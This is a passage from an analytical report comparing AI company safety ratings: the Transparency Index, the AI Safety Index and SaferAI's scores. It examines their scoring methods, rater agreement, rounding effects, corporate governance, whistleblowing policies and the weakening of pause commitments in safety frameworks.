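Each entry should also show the source and date of its information. Stanford CRFM (2025) states which seven of the 13 Transparency Index reports the companies submitted and which six the team prepared. Without this label, a reader might think a blank in the report on Mistral meant that Mistral had refused to answer. For reused answers, the most important details are the date and whether the company has since confirmed them.

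Reviewers can stop companies from using "not known" to avoid a low ranking by ranking them on their lowest possible score and printing the highest next to it. A company that does not answer then stays near the bottom until it provides evidence, so it still has a reason to answer. But reviewers should say that one company's practices are worse than another's only if its highest possible score is below the other's lowest. Mistral's whistleblowing entry would read "0.1 on current evidence, 9.6 at most; did not answer the questionnaire of April 2026."

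## Turning evidence into scores and ranks

The two largest indexes rank companies in nearly opposite ways. The Transparency Index adds up 1,300 small binary decisions, while the AI Safety Index averages a few broad judgements by seven experts. Small decisions are easier to check, but an expert can take more into account. Both methods produce precise-looking gaps between companies, some of which are too small to mean anything.

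### Two scorers and 1,300 decisions

Wan and colleagues had two team members separately decide whether each company met each indicator. The two discussed any disagreement until they settled on a score and a reason for it. They initially agreed on 89.4% of the company-indicator pairs.

That sounds high, but two people who awarded points at random would also agree fairly often. Statisticians correct for this by asking how much of the agreement that luck can't explain the scorers achieved:

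(observed agreement − agreement by luck) ÷ (1 − agreement by luck)

The result, called Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Wan and colleagues don't report it, but their figures allow a rough calculation. Suppose both scorers award points at the final average rate, 40.7%. By chance, they would both award a point on 16.6% of pairs (0.407 × 0.407) and both withhold one on 35.2% (0.593 × 0.593), agreeing on 51.7% overall. Kappa is (0.894 − 0.517) ÷ (1 − 0.517), or about 0.78. The scorers actually worked on the drafts, which averaged about 31 points, and at that rate kappa is about 0.75.

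By a common rule of thumb, kappa values above 0.8 are preferable and 0.667 is the minimum for tentative conclusions. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) applies this rule to ratings of companies' environmental and social records, using a closely related measure. By that standard, the Transparency Index's level of agreement is good but not excellent. It has improved from the 2023 and 2024 editions, which had agreement rates of about 85%, giving a kappa of roughly 0.7. Clearer definitions of the indicators may be the reason.

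Scorers disagreed 138 times, or between ten and eleven times per company on average, and these disagreements can still affect the ranking. On the pessimistic assumption that the team settled each one no better than a coin toss would, two equally open companies could easily end up four points apart. The gaps between Google (41) and Amazon (39) and between DeepSeek (32) and Meta (31) are therefore too small to establish which company is more open. Wan and colleagues also sort the companies into three groups, with average scores of 78, 36 and 15, and these groups are much safer to cite than the exact ranks.

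Agreement also doesn't show that the scorers were right, because both read the same report and could misread it in the same way. During the review period, companies changed their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators. Even if these included every indicator the scorers had disagreed about, the scorers had agreed on at least eight of them per company, on average. Some of the changes were new facts and not corrections.

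### What the weights do

Topics with more indicators count for more in the Transparency Index, but this has only a small effect on the ranking. Wan and colleagues also publish each company's percentage on 15 larger topics and the average of those percentages, which gives each of these topics the same weight. Under this average, Amazon passes Google, Meta passes DeepSeek, and xAI, which tied with Midjourney in the Index, moves a point ahead of it. The other companies keep their places. But the average leaves out the four smallest topics, including accountability.

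A topic also affects the ranking more when companies' scores on it vary widely. Inputs and the model itself have almost the same number of indicators, but scores ranged from 0 to 34 on inputs and only from 5 to 28 on the model, so inputs have more effect on the ranking. Every company passed four of the 100 indicators, including those on terms of use and a change log, so these four raise every company's score without changing the order.

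### Seven experts and six domains

The Future of Life Institute gave its panel the evidence sorted by domain and indicator, with a description of what each grade means. Reviewers gave each company one letter grade in each domain that matched their expertise, and could add a short justification. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades.

The Institute sets no weights within a domain, so each reviewer decides which indicators matter most. This lets an expert give more weight to a serious incident than to a good benchmark result, which a fixed formula might not do. It also makes grades hard to reconstruct. For example, Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral have no published safety framework, but in the safety frameworks domain Z.ai and Alibaba received a D- while DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. Some reviewers had given Z.ai and Alibaba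 credit for having dedicated safety teams. That judgement is defensible, but a reader who saw only the grades might think the two companies had weak frameworks when they had published none.

The domains are weighted equally, so the four governance indicators together count as much as the ten on information sharing. As in the Transparency Index, the ranking also depends on how much companies' grades differ within each domain. Governance grades range from F to B and existential safety grades only from F to D+, so governance separates the companies more.

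The Institute keeps individual grades confidential. This protects reviewers from pressure by the companies, but it also prevents outsiders from calculating how closely the seven reviewers agreed. A C could mean that everyone chose C, or that some chose A and others chose F. The Institute could publish the highest and lowest grade in each domain without naming any reviewer.

Confidentiality also makes it harder to compare domains. Different reviewers may have graded different domains, and a domain with stricter reviewers would look weaker even if companies did equally well in it. The Institute calls existential safety the weakest domain across the industry, which is probably true despite this problem, because the reviewers' comments on it are harsh.

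### Recalculating the grades

The Institute's full report gives the numerical value of each letter: 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A-, 3.3 for a B+ and so on down to 0 for an F. (The Future of Life Institute's web page lists only the whole letters.) Anthropic's six grades are C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, so the average should be:

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) ÷ 6 = 2.55

The published score is higher, at 2.66, because the Institute averages the exact domain scores and prints only their letters. To assign a letter, it rounds each domain score down to a listed value, so a 2.6 becomes a C+, worth 2.3, although it is closer to a B-. Calculating from the letters gives too low a score for all nine companies.

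The table shows this recalculation, the letter closest to each overall score, and the effect of leaving out current harms. The last column gives ranges because the exact domain scores are not public. Each range comes from multiplying the published score by six, subtracting the lowest and highest values that the current harms letter allows, and dividing by five.

| Company | Published score | Published letter | Closest letter | Recalculated from domain letters | Without current harms |
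|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | 2.55 | 2.59–2.65 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | 2.10 | 2.28–2.34 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | 1.95 | 1.95–2.01 |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.38–1.44 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | 0.57 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D | 0.68 | 0.64–0.70 |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | 0.45 | 0.64–0.78 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | 0.23 | 0.36–0.42 |
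| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | 0.12 | 0.26–0.40 |

If the Institute rounded to the closest letter, six of the nine companies would get a better grade and only Mistral would fail. Neither rule is wrong, and universities use both. But news stories tend to repeat the letters, and the finding that three companies failed depends on the rounding rule.

The Future of Life Institute's scorecard gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 as a C, but the text next to it in the results chapter gives a C+. The scorecard follows the rounding rule, under which a C+ starts at 2.3, so the text is probably wrong. OpenAI had 2.31 and a C+ in the Winter 2025 edition of the index. Its score fell by only 0.03, but the scorecard marks it with a downward arrow. Alibaba's score fell by 0.11, from 0.98 to 0.87, and has no arrow because both scores are a D-. The scores are therefore a better basis for describing trends than the grades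 or arrows.

Ranks have the same problem. Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba by only 0.01, so they are effectively tied. If all seven reviewers graded a domain, one reviewer changing an F to a D- would raise a company's overall score by 0.017 (0.7 ÷ 7 reviewers ÷ 6 domains), which is more than the gap. Alibaba would rank higher on the published letter grades, because it has a D- for governance while Z.ai has an F, and their grades in every other domain are the same.

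The top of the ranking is much steadier, with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta staying in that order whichever domain is left out. Lower down, the main change comes from dropping the current harms domain, in which xAI received an F and Z.ai and Alibaba each received a C-. Without that domain, the three score about the same. Readers therefore have reason to rate xAI below the other two if they care about harm that has already happened, but little reason if they care mostly about how companies prepare for future risks.

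### How SaferAI scores safety frameworks

SaferAI's method has features of both indexes. It has fixed criteria and weights, but scorers grade companies on each criterion instead of marking it as met or not. Stelling and colleagues use seven levels: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. A framework gets 0% if it doesn't mention the subject, 50% if it covers the subject in reasonable detail but with important gaps, and 100% only if it meets the highest possible standard. Wording such as "we will" scores higher than "we may consider" because outsiders can't hold a company to the second.

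The 65 criteria belong to four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, deciding how much risk is acceptable and how to measure it, reducing risks, and governance. Within each dimension the weights are nested. In the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Identification* (2025), a score sheet from an earlier Safety Index that used SaferAI's criteria, identifying risks is worth 25% of the total. Known risks make up 40% of that, and half of that 40% depends on whether the company covers the risks that researchers have described, so this criterion is worth 5% of the total (0.25 × 0.4 × 0.5). Another criterion, on whether outside testers have the expertise to spot unknown risks, is worth about 0.5%.

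One researcher first scored three of the dimensions, another scored governance, and two more checked all the scores. Stelling and colleagues say they continued until disagreements were minimal, but give no agreement rate. They publish a quotation, a reason and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores. A company or critic can therefore dispute any single judgement, which is impossible with the Safety Index.

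The twelve companies scored as follows.

| Company | Governance | Reducing risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 11% | 27% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 24% | 28% | 13% | 7% | 18% |
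| Amazon | 22% | 23% | 16% | 11% | 18% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% | 16% |
| Nvidia | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% | 11% |
| Naver | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% | 8% |

(SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, a company from Abu Dhabi.)

These percentages are low partly because SaferAI compares the companies with older industries that have had decades to develop their practices. Stelling and colleagues therefore also calculate that a company would score 51%, nearly three times the median of 18%, if it copied the best existing practice on every criterion. This result is a useful reply to companies that call stronger commitments impractical, because at least one competitor has already made each of the commitments needed to reach 51%, on paper.

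A company that copied the best practice for analysing risks would still score only 28% in that area. Every company scores below 25% on defining how much risk it will accept, and most use words such as "severe" without saying how they would measure severity. Nearly all score zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has yet identified.

As in the other reviews, small gaps between companies' scores mean little. Stelling and colleagues say the line between 25% and 50% isn't always sharp. If the criterion on covering known risks still has its earlier weight, raising a company's score on it by one level, from 50% to 75%, adds 1.25 points to the company's total. That is enough to swap the ranks of Anthropic and OpenAI, or of Meta and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's lead also depends on the governance dimension. Without it, OpenAI leads Anthropic by 33% to 29%, and Meta and Google DeepMind tie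 at 23%.

### Why ratings of the same company disagree

Investors have had this problem for years with ESG ratings, which cover companies' environmental, social and governance record. Berg and colleagues compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 firms using correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The average correlation between pairs of agencies was 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings. Governance had the lowest correlation of the three areas, at 0.30. Agencies even disagreed on whether a firm's chairperson and chief executive were different people, which should be a simple fact, and their ratings on this had a correlation of 0.59.

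Berg and colleagues then worked out where the disagreement came from. They sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use or lobbying, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. For each agency they estimated the weights that best reproduced its published ratings, counting missing data as zero. They could then divide the difference between any two ratings into three parts:

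- scope, which comes from categories that only one agency covers
- measurement, which is the difference that remains on shared categories when both agencies use the same weights
- weight, which is whatever is left.

Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for only 6%, so the agencies would have disagreed nearly as much even if they had agreed on how important each factor was.

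Some disagreement also cancelled out in the totals. The average correlation was 0.53 for the whole environmental rating, but 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy. A single category score, which readers often pick out, may therefore be less reliable than the overall rating.

The same estimates would be meaningless for the few AI companies that several reviews cover, but the three kinds of difference still help explain why those reviews disagree. Five companies appear in the Safety Index, the Transparency Index and SaferAI's ratings.

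| Company | Safety Index, overall | Safety Index, safety frameworks | Transparency Index | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B- | 46 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | 35 | 33% |
| Google (DeepMind) | 2.01 | C | 41 | 20% |
| Meta | 1.32 | C- | 31 | 21% |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | 14 | 16% |

Anthropic ranks first and xAI last in all three ratings. Only the ranks between them differ, with Google second in the Transparency Index, third in the Safety Index and fourth in SaferAI's ratings.

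Three more companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, appear in both the Safety Index and the Transparency Index. Across all eight shared companies, the two indexes rank the same company higher in 23 of the 28 possible pairs, and their scores have a correlation of 0.84. That correlation is far higher than for ESG ratings, but it is weak evidence that these reviewers measure more reliably. With only eight companies, a few obvious leaders and laggards can produce a high correlation.

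#### Differences in scope

Google beats OpenAI in the Transparency Index mainly on subjects that the Safety Index hardly covers, which is largely why the two indexes rank the companies differently. Wan and colleagues gave Google four of the 12 points for how it acquires training data and gave OpenAI one. Google also did better on access to the model and on how it releases and distributes it. On three subjects closer to safety, namely risks, safeguards in the model and monitoring after release, OpenAI earned 12 of 17 points, Anthropic 11, Google six, Meta three and xAI none. The Safety Index's panel ranked the five in roughly the same order on risk assessment, with OpenAI first and Google DeepMind slightly behind the top two.

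The difference in scope also explains most of DeepSeek's unusual results. Among the eight companies that both indexes rate, DeepSeek ranks fourth in the Transparency Index and seventh in the Safety Index. Seven of its 32 transparency points come from describing its computing resources and model design, information that matters to someone who wants to understand or rebuild the model. It earned no points for monitoring after release or for safeguards in the products that others build on the model.

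#### Differences in measurement

The two indexes also measure some of the same subjects differently. Google earned only one of the Transparency Index's five points on risks, while the Safety Index gave it a C+ for risk assessment, the same grade as OpenAI. Wan and colleagues gave Google a low score partly because it did not publish its risk tests when it released the model or name the outsiders it had hired to run tests. The Safety Index's panel judged how rigorous the testing was, and a company can test carefully but publish late. Wan and colleagues also scored an earlier model, Gemini 2.5, while the panel's evidence was about later ones.

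Comparing SaferAI's ratings with the Safety Index's domain on safety frameworks is more informative, because the Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence. The results are mostly close, as expected when the scope is nearly the same. But the two rank Meta and Google DeepMind in opposite order. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead, while the panel gives Meta a C- and Google DeepMind a C.

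Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta describes in more detail how its models could cause a catastrophe and how it will monitor them after release, while Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". A clear commitment earns credit under their criteria even if the process behind it is poor, whereas the panel could also consider quality. Some panel members praised Google DeepMind's security levels and found Meta's coverage of chemical and biological risks inadequate. AI Lab Watch, which looked at much more than frameworks, also rated Google DeepMind above Meta, but by a far larger margin than the panel did (20% to 5%).

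Timing may explain some of the difference. Companies revise their frameworks often, and SaferAI's scores for Anthropic are for version 2.2, from May 2025. Anthropic released version 3 in February 2026, so the panel judged a newer document. Before concluding that two reviewers disagree about a company, a researcher should check that both read the same version of its framework.

#### When one good impression affects every grade

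Berg and colleagues also found that agencies that rated a firm highly in one category tended to rate it highly in others. This "rater effect", or halo effect, explained about 15% of the variation in category scores after they allowed for real differences between firms and categories. They suggest that it may arise when an analyst specialises in certain firms and forms a general opinion of each.

The Safety Index is more vulnerable to halo effects than the Transparency Index. Its reviewers are experts who know these companies well, and each gives a broad grade, often in several domains. Anthropic has the highest letter grade, or ties for it, in all six domains. It may be better in every domain, or reviewers' good opinion of its research may raise their grades for its governance. The Institute could test for this with its existing grades by checking whether reviewers who rate a company above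 the panel's average in one domain also do so in others.

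## What the reviews find about company governance

The evidence behind the AI Safety Index's governance grades is more useful than the grades to anyone who wants to know who controls a company, who can stop a release and what happens to staff who object. The evidence often shows whether a company lacks a safeguard or just hasn't described one, which the grades don't show.

### Who controls the companies

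An ordinary company's managers answer to shareholders, who mostly want profit. The Future of Life Institute looks for legal arrangements that let a company put safety first even when this costs money, and it found them only at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both are public benefit corporations, American companies whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit.

OpenAI also has a controlling non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, which held a stake worth about $130 billion after the restructuring of October 2025. A committee of the Foundation oversees safety and security across the group. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending the non-profit's control, but it dropped that part of the plan five months later under outside pressure. An expert told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify the agreement behind the current structure if that structure made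 it hard to sell shares at a good price.

Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial stake in the company. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust alone holds a special class of shares, which lets it elect and remove a growing number of directors. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston quotes an announcement of 14 April 2026 that directors appointed by the Trust now form a majority of the board. The Institute's evidence cut-off was seven weeks after the announcement, but the Institute reused its Summer 2025 entry, which describes the majority as still to come.

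This power matters less if someone else can take it away. AI Lab Watch complained in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* that Anthropic had not published the Trust's terms and that stockholders could apparently overrule or abolish it. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could do so. Anthropic disclosed more details on 26 October in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which a company files before selling shares to the public. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026) put founder control first in their headline, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the founders will largely run the company through a special share, that they and the employees can together overrule the Trust, and that the Trust will take charge only once enough founders have left.

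If that reading is right, the Trust is a weaker check than its board majority suggests. The panel gave Anthropic a B for governance months before the filing, so the grade is best read alongside the filing, which supplies at least some of the missing disclosure.

xAI gave up a legal safeguard 15 months before the press reported it. The company registered in Nevada as an ordinary business in March 2023 and became a benefit corporation a month later, with the purpose of creating "a material positive impact on society and the environment". In May 2024 it dropped that status without announcing it. It still described itself as a benefit corporation when it sued OpenAI that November, and again in court in May 2025. The press reported the change in August 2025.

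xAI's court filings would have misled a reviewer about its legal form, although court filings are usually strong evidence. The reliable source was the amended charter xAI filed with the state. Reviewers should therefore check each company's legal form in the official register for every edition. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 in a deal that valued xAI at about $250 billion. The Institute records the sale but not who at SpaceX can now overrule xAI's managers.

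For the other six companies, the Institute says little more than "For-profit company". This shows that it found no special legal duty to the public, but not who holds the votes. Google's parent company and Meta, as listed companies, disclose voting rights to US regulators, but the review leaves this information out.

### Who can stop a release

The best evidence on release decisions comes from the companies' safety frameworks. Five of the nine companies have published one, and the Future of Life Institute compared the frameworks' provisions on authority.

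| Company | Who decides | Who can overrule them | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive, with the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust must approve if the decision rests largely on a comparison with competitors' risks | Whether the board or the Trust can veto other releases |
| OpenAI | Company leaders, on the advice of a Safety Advisory Group | The board's Safety and Security Committee | How often leaders reject the advice |
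| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate governance function" | Not stated | Which body this is, and whether it can refuse the executives |
| Meta | The Chief AI Officer | Not stated, though the board has general oversight | Whether the board has a say in individual releases |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Who decides, and on what grounds |

OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice, and the Future of Life Institute recommends removing that power. OpenAI already discloses the power, so the gap is in safeguards rather than disclosure. The argument for keeping it is that someone has to be responsible for the final decision, and the board's committee can still reverse that decision. But outsiders can't tell how the arrangement works when the leaders and the group disagree. According to OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, the group placed one version in the "High" risk category, which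 requires extra safeguards before release. That shows the group can reach an inconvenient conclusion, but not what happens when leaders reject one. OpenAI could publish a yearly count of the recommendations its leaders rejected.

Google DeepMind is harder to judge. An earlier version of its framework named three councils that could approve its response to a dangerous model, so it probably has a decision-making body that it doesn't identify. But it may lack a body that can halt a release against its executives' wishes, since no evidence shows that one exists. A useful question for the next questionnaire would be whether any named group can overrule the chief executive.

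At Meta, the Chief AI Officer clearly decides on releases. The framework doesn't mention a board power to stop a release, but this isn't evidence that the board lacks one, because boards can normally overrule executives. Outsiders can't see whether the board would hear about a disputed release in time to stop it.

xAI has both problems. Someone there must approve releases, and the company hasn't disclosed who. But its framework also states that the benefits of releasing a model may outweigh the risks that a test has identified. A bad test result therefore doesn't have to stop a release, and this is a missing rule that more disclosure wouldn't fix.

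DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral have no published framework. They have signed general commitments that ask companies to assign responsibility for safety, but the Institute found no public document showing how they do it, though they may have internal rules. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Mistral objected that the index penalises open models, whose users can add their own safety controls, and that a few companies shouldn't decide in private what is safe for everyone. The second point is a fair argument for outside scrutiny. But nobody can recall an open model once others have downloaded it, so the decision to release one matters more than the decision to release a closed model.

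Outside checks are rare. Anthropic promises a third-party review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were good. OpenAI's framework provides for independent security audits. The Institute found no audit arrangements in the frameworks of Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI.

### Whistleblowing policies on paper

If a company's leaders ignore a warning, its staff may be the only people who know about it. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish a whistleblowing policy. Google DeepMind and Meta described theirs in the questionnaire, and the other five have disclosed only fragments of a policy or nothing. The table shows which companies the Future of Life Institute rated at least 7 out of 10 on selected protections.

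| Protection | Companies rated 7 or higher |
|---|---|
| Several ways to report a concern | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| No punishment for honest mistakes | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| Confidentiality | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| A list of banned forms of retaliation | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Protection for reporting breaches of the safety framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta |
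| A statement that contracts can't prevent safety reports | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Anonymous reports that investigators can reply to | Anthropic |
| Written confirmation within seven days | OpenAI |
| Protection for going to the media as a last resort | Google DeepMind |
| Regular training for staff | Meta |
| A right to appeal against the outcome | None |
| A year of monitoring for later retaliation | None |
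| Regular measurement of results | None |
| Independent certification | None |

Companies tend to document how they receive reports, but not what happens afterwards. Several protections exist at only one company, which suggests the others could adopt them without much difficulty.

Two of the ratings look doubtful. OpenAI received 10 for listing banned forms of retaliation with examples, although it had ticked none of them in the questionnaire. Either the policy contains a list that OpenAI overlooked when answering, or the rating is too high. Anthropic received 0 on whether it has a separate channel for complaints about senior executives. But according to the Institute's own evidence on safety frameworks, a board member receives complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer, which probably deserves some credit.

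All nine companies score 0 on the last three protections in the table, but the zeros don't all mean the same thing. Monitoring for later retaliation matters because a manager can wait until the next pay review to punish someone. A personnel department could be monitoring for this without mentioning it in a policy, so these zeros show only that the companies haven't disclosed any monitoring.

Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens publish how many reports they receive and what came of them, but none of the nine companies does. Whether the nine count reports internally is unknown. Independent certification is the most likely of the three to be absent, since a company that had paid for a certificate would have good reason to show it.

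### Comparing policies with track records

A good policy doesn't help staff if the company punishes them anyway, so the Future of Life Institute collects reports of disputes with employees. Its reviewers concluded that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba didn't match their policies, though the evidence for this varies a lot.

The evidence on non-disparagement agreements is strongest for Meta. At the company's request, an arbitrator barred a former director, Sarah Wynn-Williams, from promoting her memoir about working there or disparaging Meta, with a fine of $50,000 for each breach. Meta relied on an agreement she had signed when she left. It also scored 0 on whether it states that such agreements can't prevent safety reports, which is consistent with its conduct in this case. The memoir isn't a report about AI safety, but an employee with a safety concern could reasonably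 expect similar treatment.

Alibaba is a clear but old case of retaliation. In 2021 an employee publicly accused her manager and a client of sexual assault, after internal complaints had led to no action. Alibaba fired the manager, but later also fired the employee for "spreading false information", along with ten colleagues who had publicised the case internally. Its code of ethics, filed with US regulators in 2014, had promised no retaliation. The Institute tells reviewers to give evidence from the past two years twice the weight of older cases, which favours companies that have since improved.

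The evidence on OpenAI is weaker. In January 2026 it fired an executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotic content in ChatGPT, and gave sexual discrimination as the reason. The timing doesn't show whether the executive's opposition led to the firing. OpenAI's earlier disputes over contracts that discouraged departing employees from criticising the company are more relevant to safety, and in June 2024 they led to a public campaign for stronger whistleblower rights.

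Google's record includes three recent legal claims, of which only the first is about AI. An AI engineer at DeepMind says Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work for Israel. Google disputes his account. A former director at Google Cloud says he faced retaliation after reporting a supervisor's misconduct. A British sales employee claimed that Google had punished her for reporting a manager, but the judge dismissed all her claims, so her case shouldn't count against Google.

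The Institute found no recent reports of retaliation at Anthropic. This is somewhat reassuring because in July 2024 Anthropic publicly gave up using non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, so people who leave are freer to complain. But Google has far more employees, so it would have more disputes even if it treated people equally well.

A staff survey would be a fairer comparison. The Institute describes good practice as an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. No such survey appears in any of its nine entries. Companies often survey their staff, so unpublished results may exist.

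### The White House commitments

Companies also make promises directly to governments. Fifteen companies signed eight White House commitments in 2023, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang and colleagues turned the wording of these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four indicators, including whether the company takes steps to protect children.

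They then looked for evidence published by the companies themselves by the end of 2024. They searched by hand first, then used the AI search engine Perplexity to look for more on each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. A company earned a point only if its documents showed that it had done what it promised.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which are also the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Wang and colleagues point out this correlation. The scoring probably creates some of it, because three or four indicators measure whether a company shares information with others and takes part in a forum for doing so, and membership would help a company score well on those.

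Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Only five of the 16 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) scored above zero. These scores mostly reflect a lack of disclosure. Companies have good reason not to publish details of their defences that could help thieves, though Wang and colleagues argue that most could say more without harming themselves. Some of the companies hardly develop models. The promise also covers only proprietary and unreleased weights, so it matters less for a company like Meta, which released many of its weights.

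Other low scores also need careful interpretation. Apple had signed the commitments only five months before the evidence cut-off. The first seven companies had promised to apply them only to models more powerful than any on the market in July 2023, so a company with weaker models could argue that the commitments did not cover it. A score of zero comes close to showing a broken promise only on public reporting.

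The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, since companies may already have been doing many of these things. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments state what evidence would count as success and fit the kind of business that signs them. They also recommend requiring each company to report publicly, for example after six months, on what it did differently because of its promise.

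### Promises to pause

In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute compared the wording of earlier and later safety frameworks and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

| Company | Earlier text | Later text |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It will pause scaling or delay release whenever it can't meet its own safety requirements (2023) | It will delay as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead (2026) |
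| OpenAI | It will release only models with a risk of "medium" or below after safeguards | It will halt development at the "Critical" level until it has specified safeguards, but may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a risky system without comparable ones (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | It "would" put development or release on hold; in the next version, its response "may" include this | No promise to pause |
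| Meta | It will stop development at the "Critical" level and not release at the "High" level | It will develop or release with safeguards at these levels (2026) |

The problem is weaker promises rather than poor disclosure, since anyone can compare the published versions. The weaker promises don't prove that any of the four companies has already released a model it would once have held back.

The changes also differ in size. Google DeepMind removed its promise to pause, but it still says it will release a model to the public only after finding the remaining risk acceptable. OpenAI can lower its requirements only if it says so publicly, the overall risk of severe harm doesn't rise, and its safeguards stay stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI's old and new texts are hard to compare because the old one is about releasing models and the new one is mainly about developing them.

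Anthropic argues that catastrophic risk depends on what several developers do, so strong measures by one company alone could be counterproductive. This argument has some force, because if the most careful company stops and the others continue, less careful companies will have the most advanced models. The reviewers reply that when every company makes its caution depend on its competitors, each can cite the others as a reason to do less. Both arguments can be true, so it matters that Anthropic requires its board and Trust to approve decisions based largely on comparisons with competitors. The October 2026 filing makes that rule look weaker, if the founders and employees can overrule the Trust. The Institute's evidence includes no explanation from Google DeepMind or Meta for their changes.

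Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, told the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". His claim goes further than the companies' written policies, which still require safeguards or a judgement that the risk is acceptable. Axios notes that several panel members are known for warning about advanced AI, but readers can check the changes in the policies' wording for themselves.

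In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. According to the Institute, this support depends on several leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping together under terms that everyone can verify. None of the companies has said what would trigger the pause, what would end it or who would decide. Mowshowitz also reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but won't slow down unless the whole industry does. Reviewers can't test such a promise until competitors agree to it, whereas they could have checked the 2023 version against Anthropic's next release.

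## What the reviews find about training, testing, incidents and use

Companies are fairly open about the rules for using their models but reveal much less about what goes into the models and what people do with them. The table gives some of the average scores that Wan and colleagues calculated for 13 companies in 2025. One column leaves out IBM and Writer because they earned so many of the points.

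| Subject (number of indicators) | Average | Average without IBM and Writer | Companies with no points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data (5) | 15% | 5% | 8 |
| Usage data (5) | 25% | 13% | 6 |
| Computing power, including energy (9) | 26% | 12% | 4 |
| Impact, meaning who uses the model and where (7) | 29% | 18% | 4 |
| How the company acquires training data (12) | 31% | 22% | 3 |
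| Risks (5) | 32% | 25% | 4 |
| Rules for users (5) | 69% | 67% | 0 |

### Training data and computing power

The five indicators on data properties cover the size of the training data, its mix of languages, its mix of subjects, whether any outsider can examine it, and whether the company describes it fully enough for others to rebuild it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta earned one point each, for size. Writer earned two, and every other company except IBM earned none. A business that wants a model for Swahili speakers therefore usually can't find out how much Swahili was in the training data. IBM is the only company that gives outsiders such as auditors access to its data, according to Stanford HAI.

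Nine companies name the provider of their computing power. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI score only this one of the nine points on computing power, and it reveals only that they use their own computers. Only IBM and Writer disclose how much computing their models took. Wan and colleagues add that the developers who disclose least are those whose models probably took the most computing, according to estimates by the research group Epoch AI.

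None of the 13 companies, including IBM, discloses how much its training data overlaps with the questions it uses to test its model. If the training data included the questions, a high score may reflect memorization more than ability. Outsiders can't check for this without the data. But a company could publish the share of test questions that appear in its training data without publishing the data itself, so trade secrecy is a weak excuse for not disclosing the overlap.

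Some companies take care not to run safety tests on material their models were trained on. The Future of Life Institute records that OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on virology questions that the biosecurity organisation SecureBio keeps out of training sets. Meta removed a set of machine-learning contests from its training data before using them as a test.

### Environmental impact

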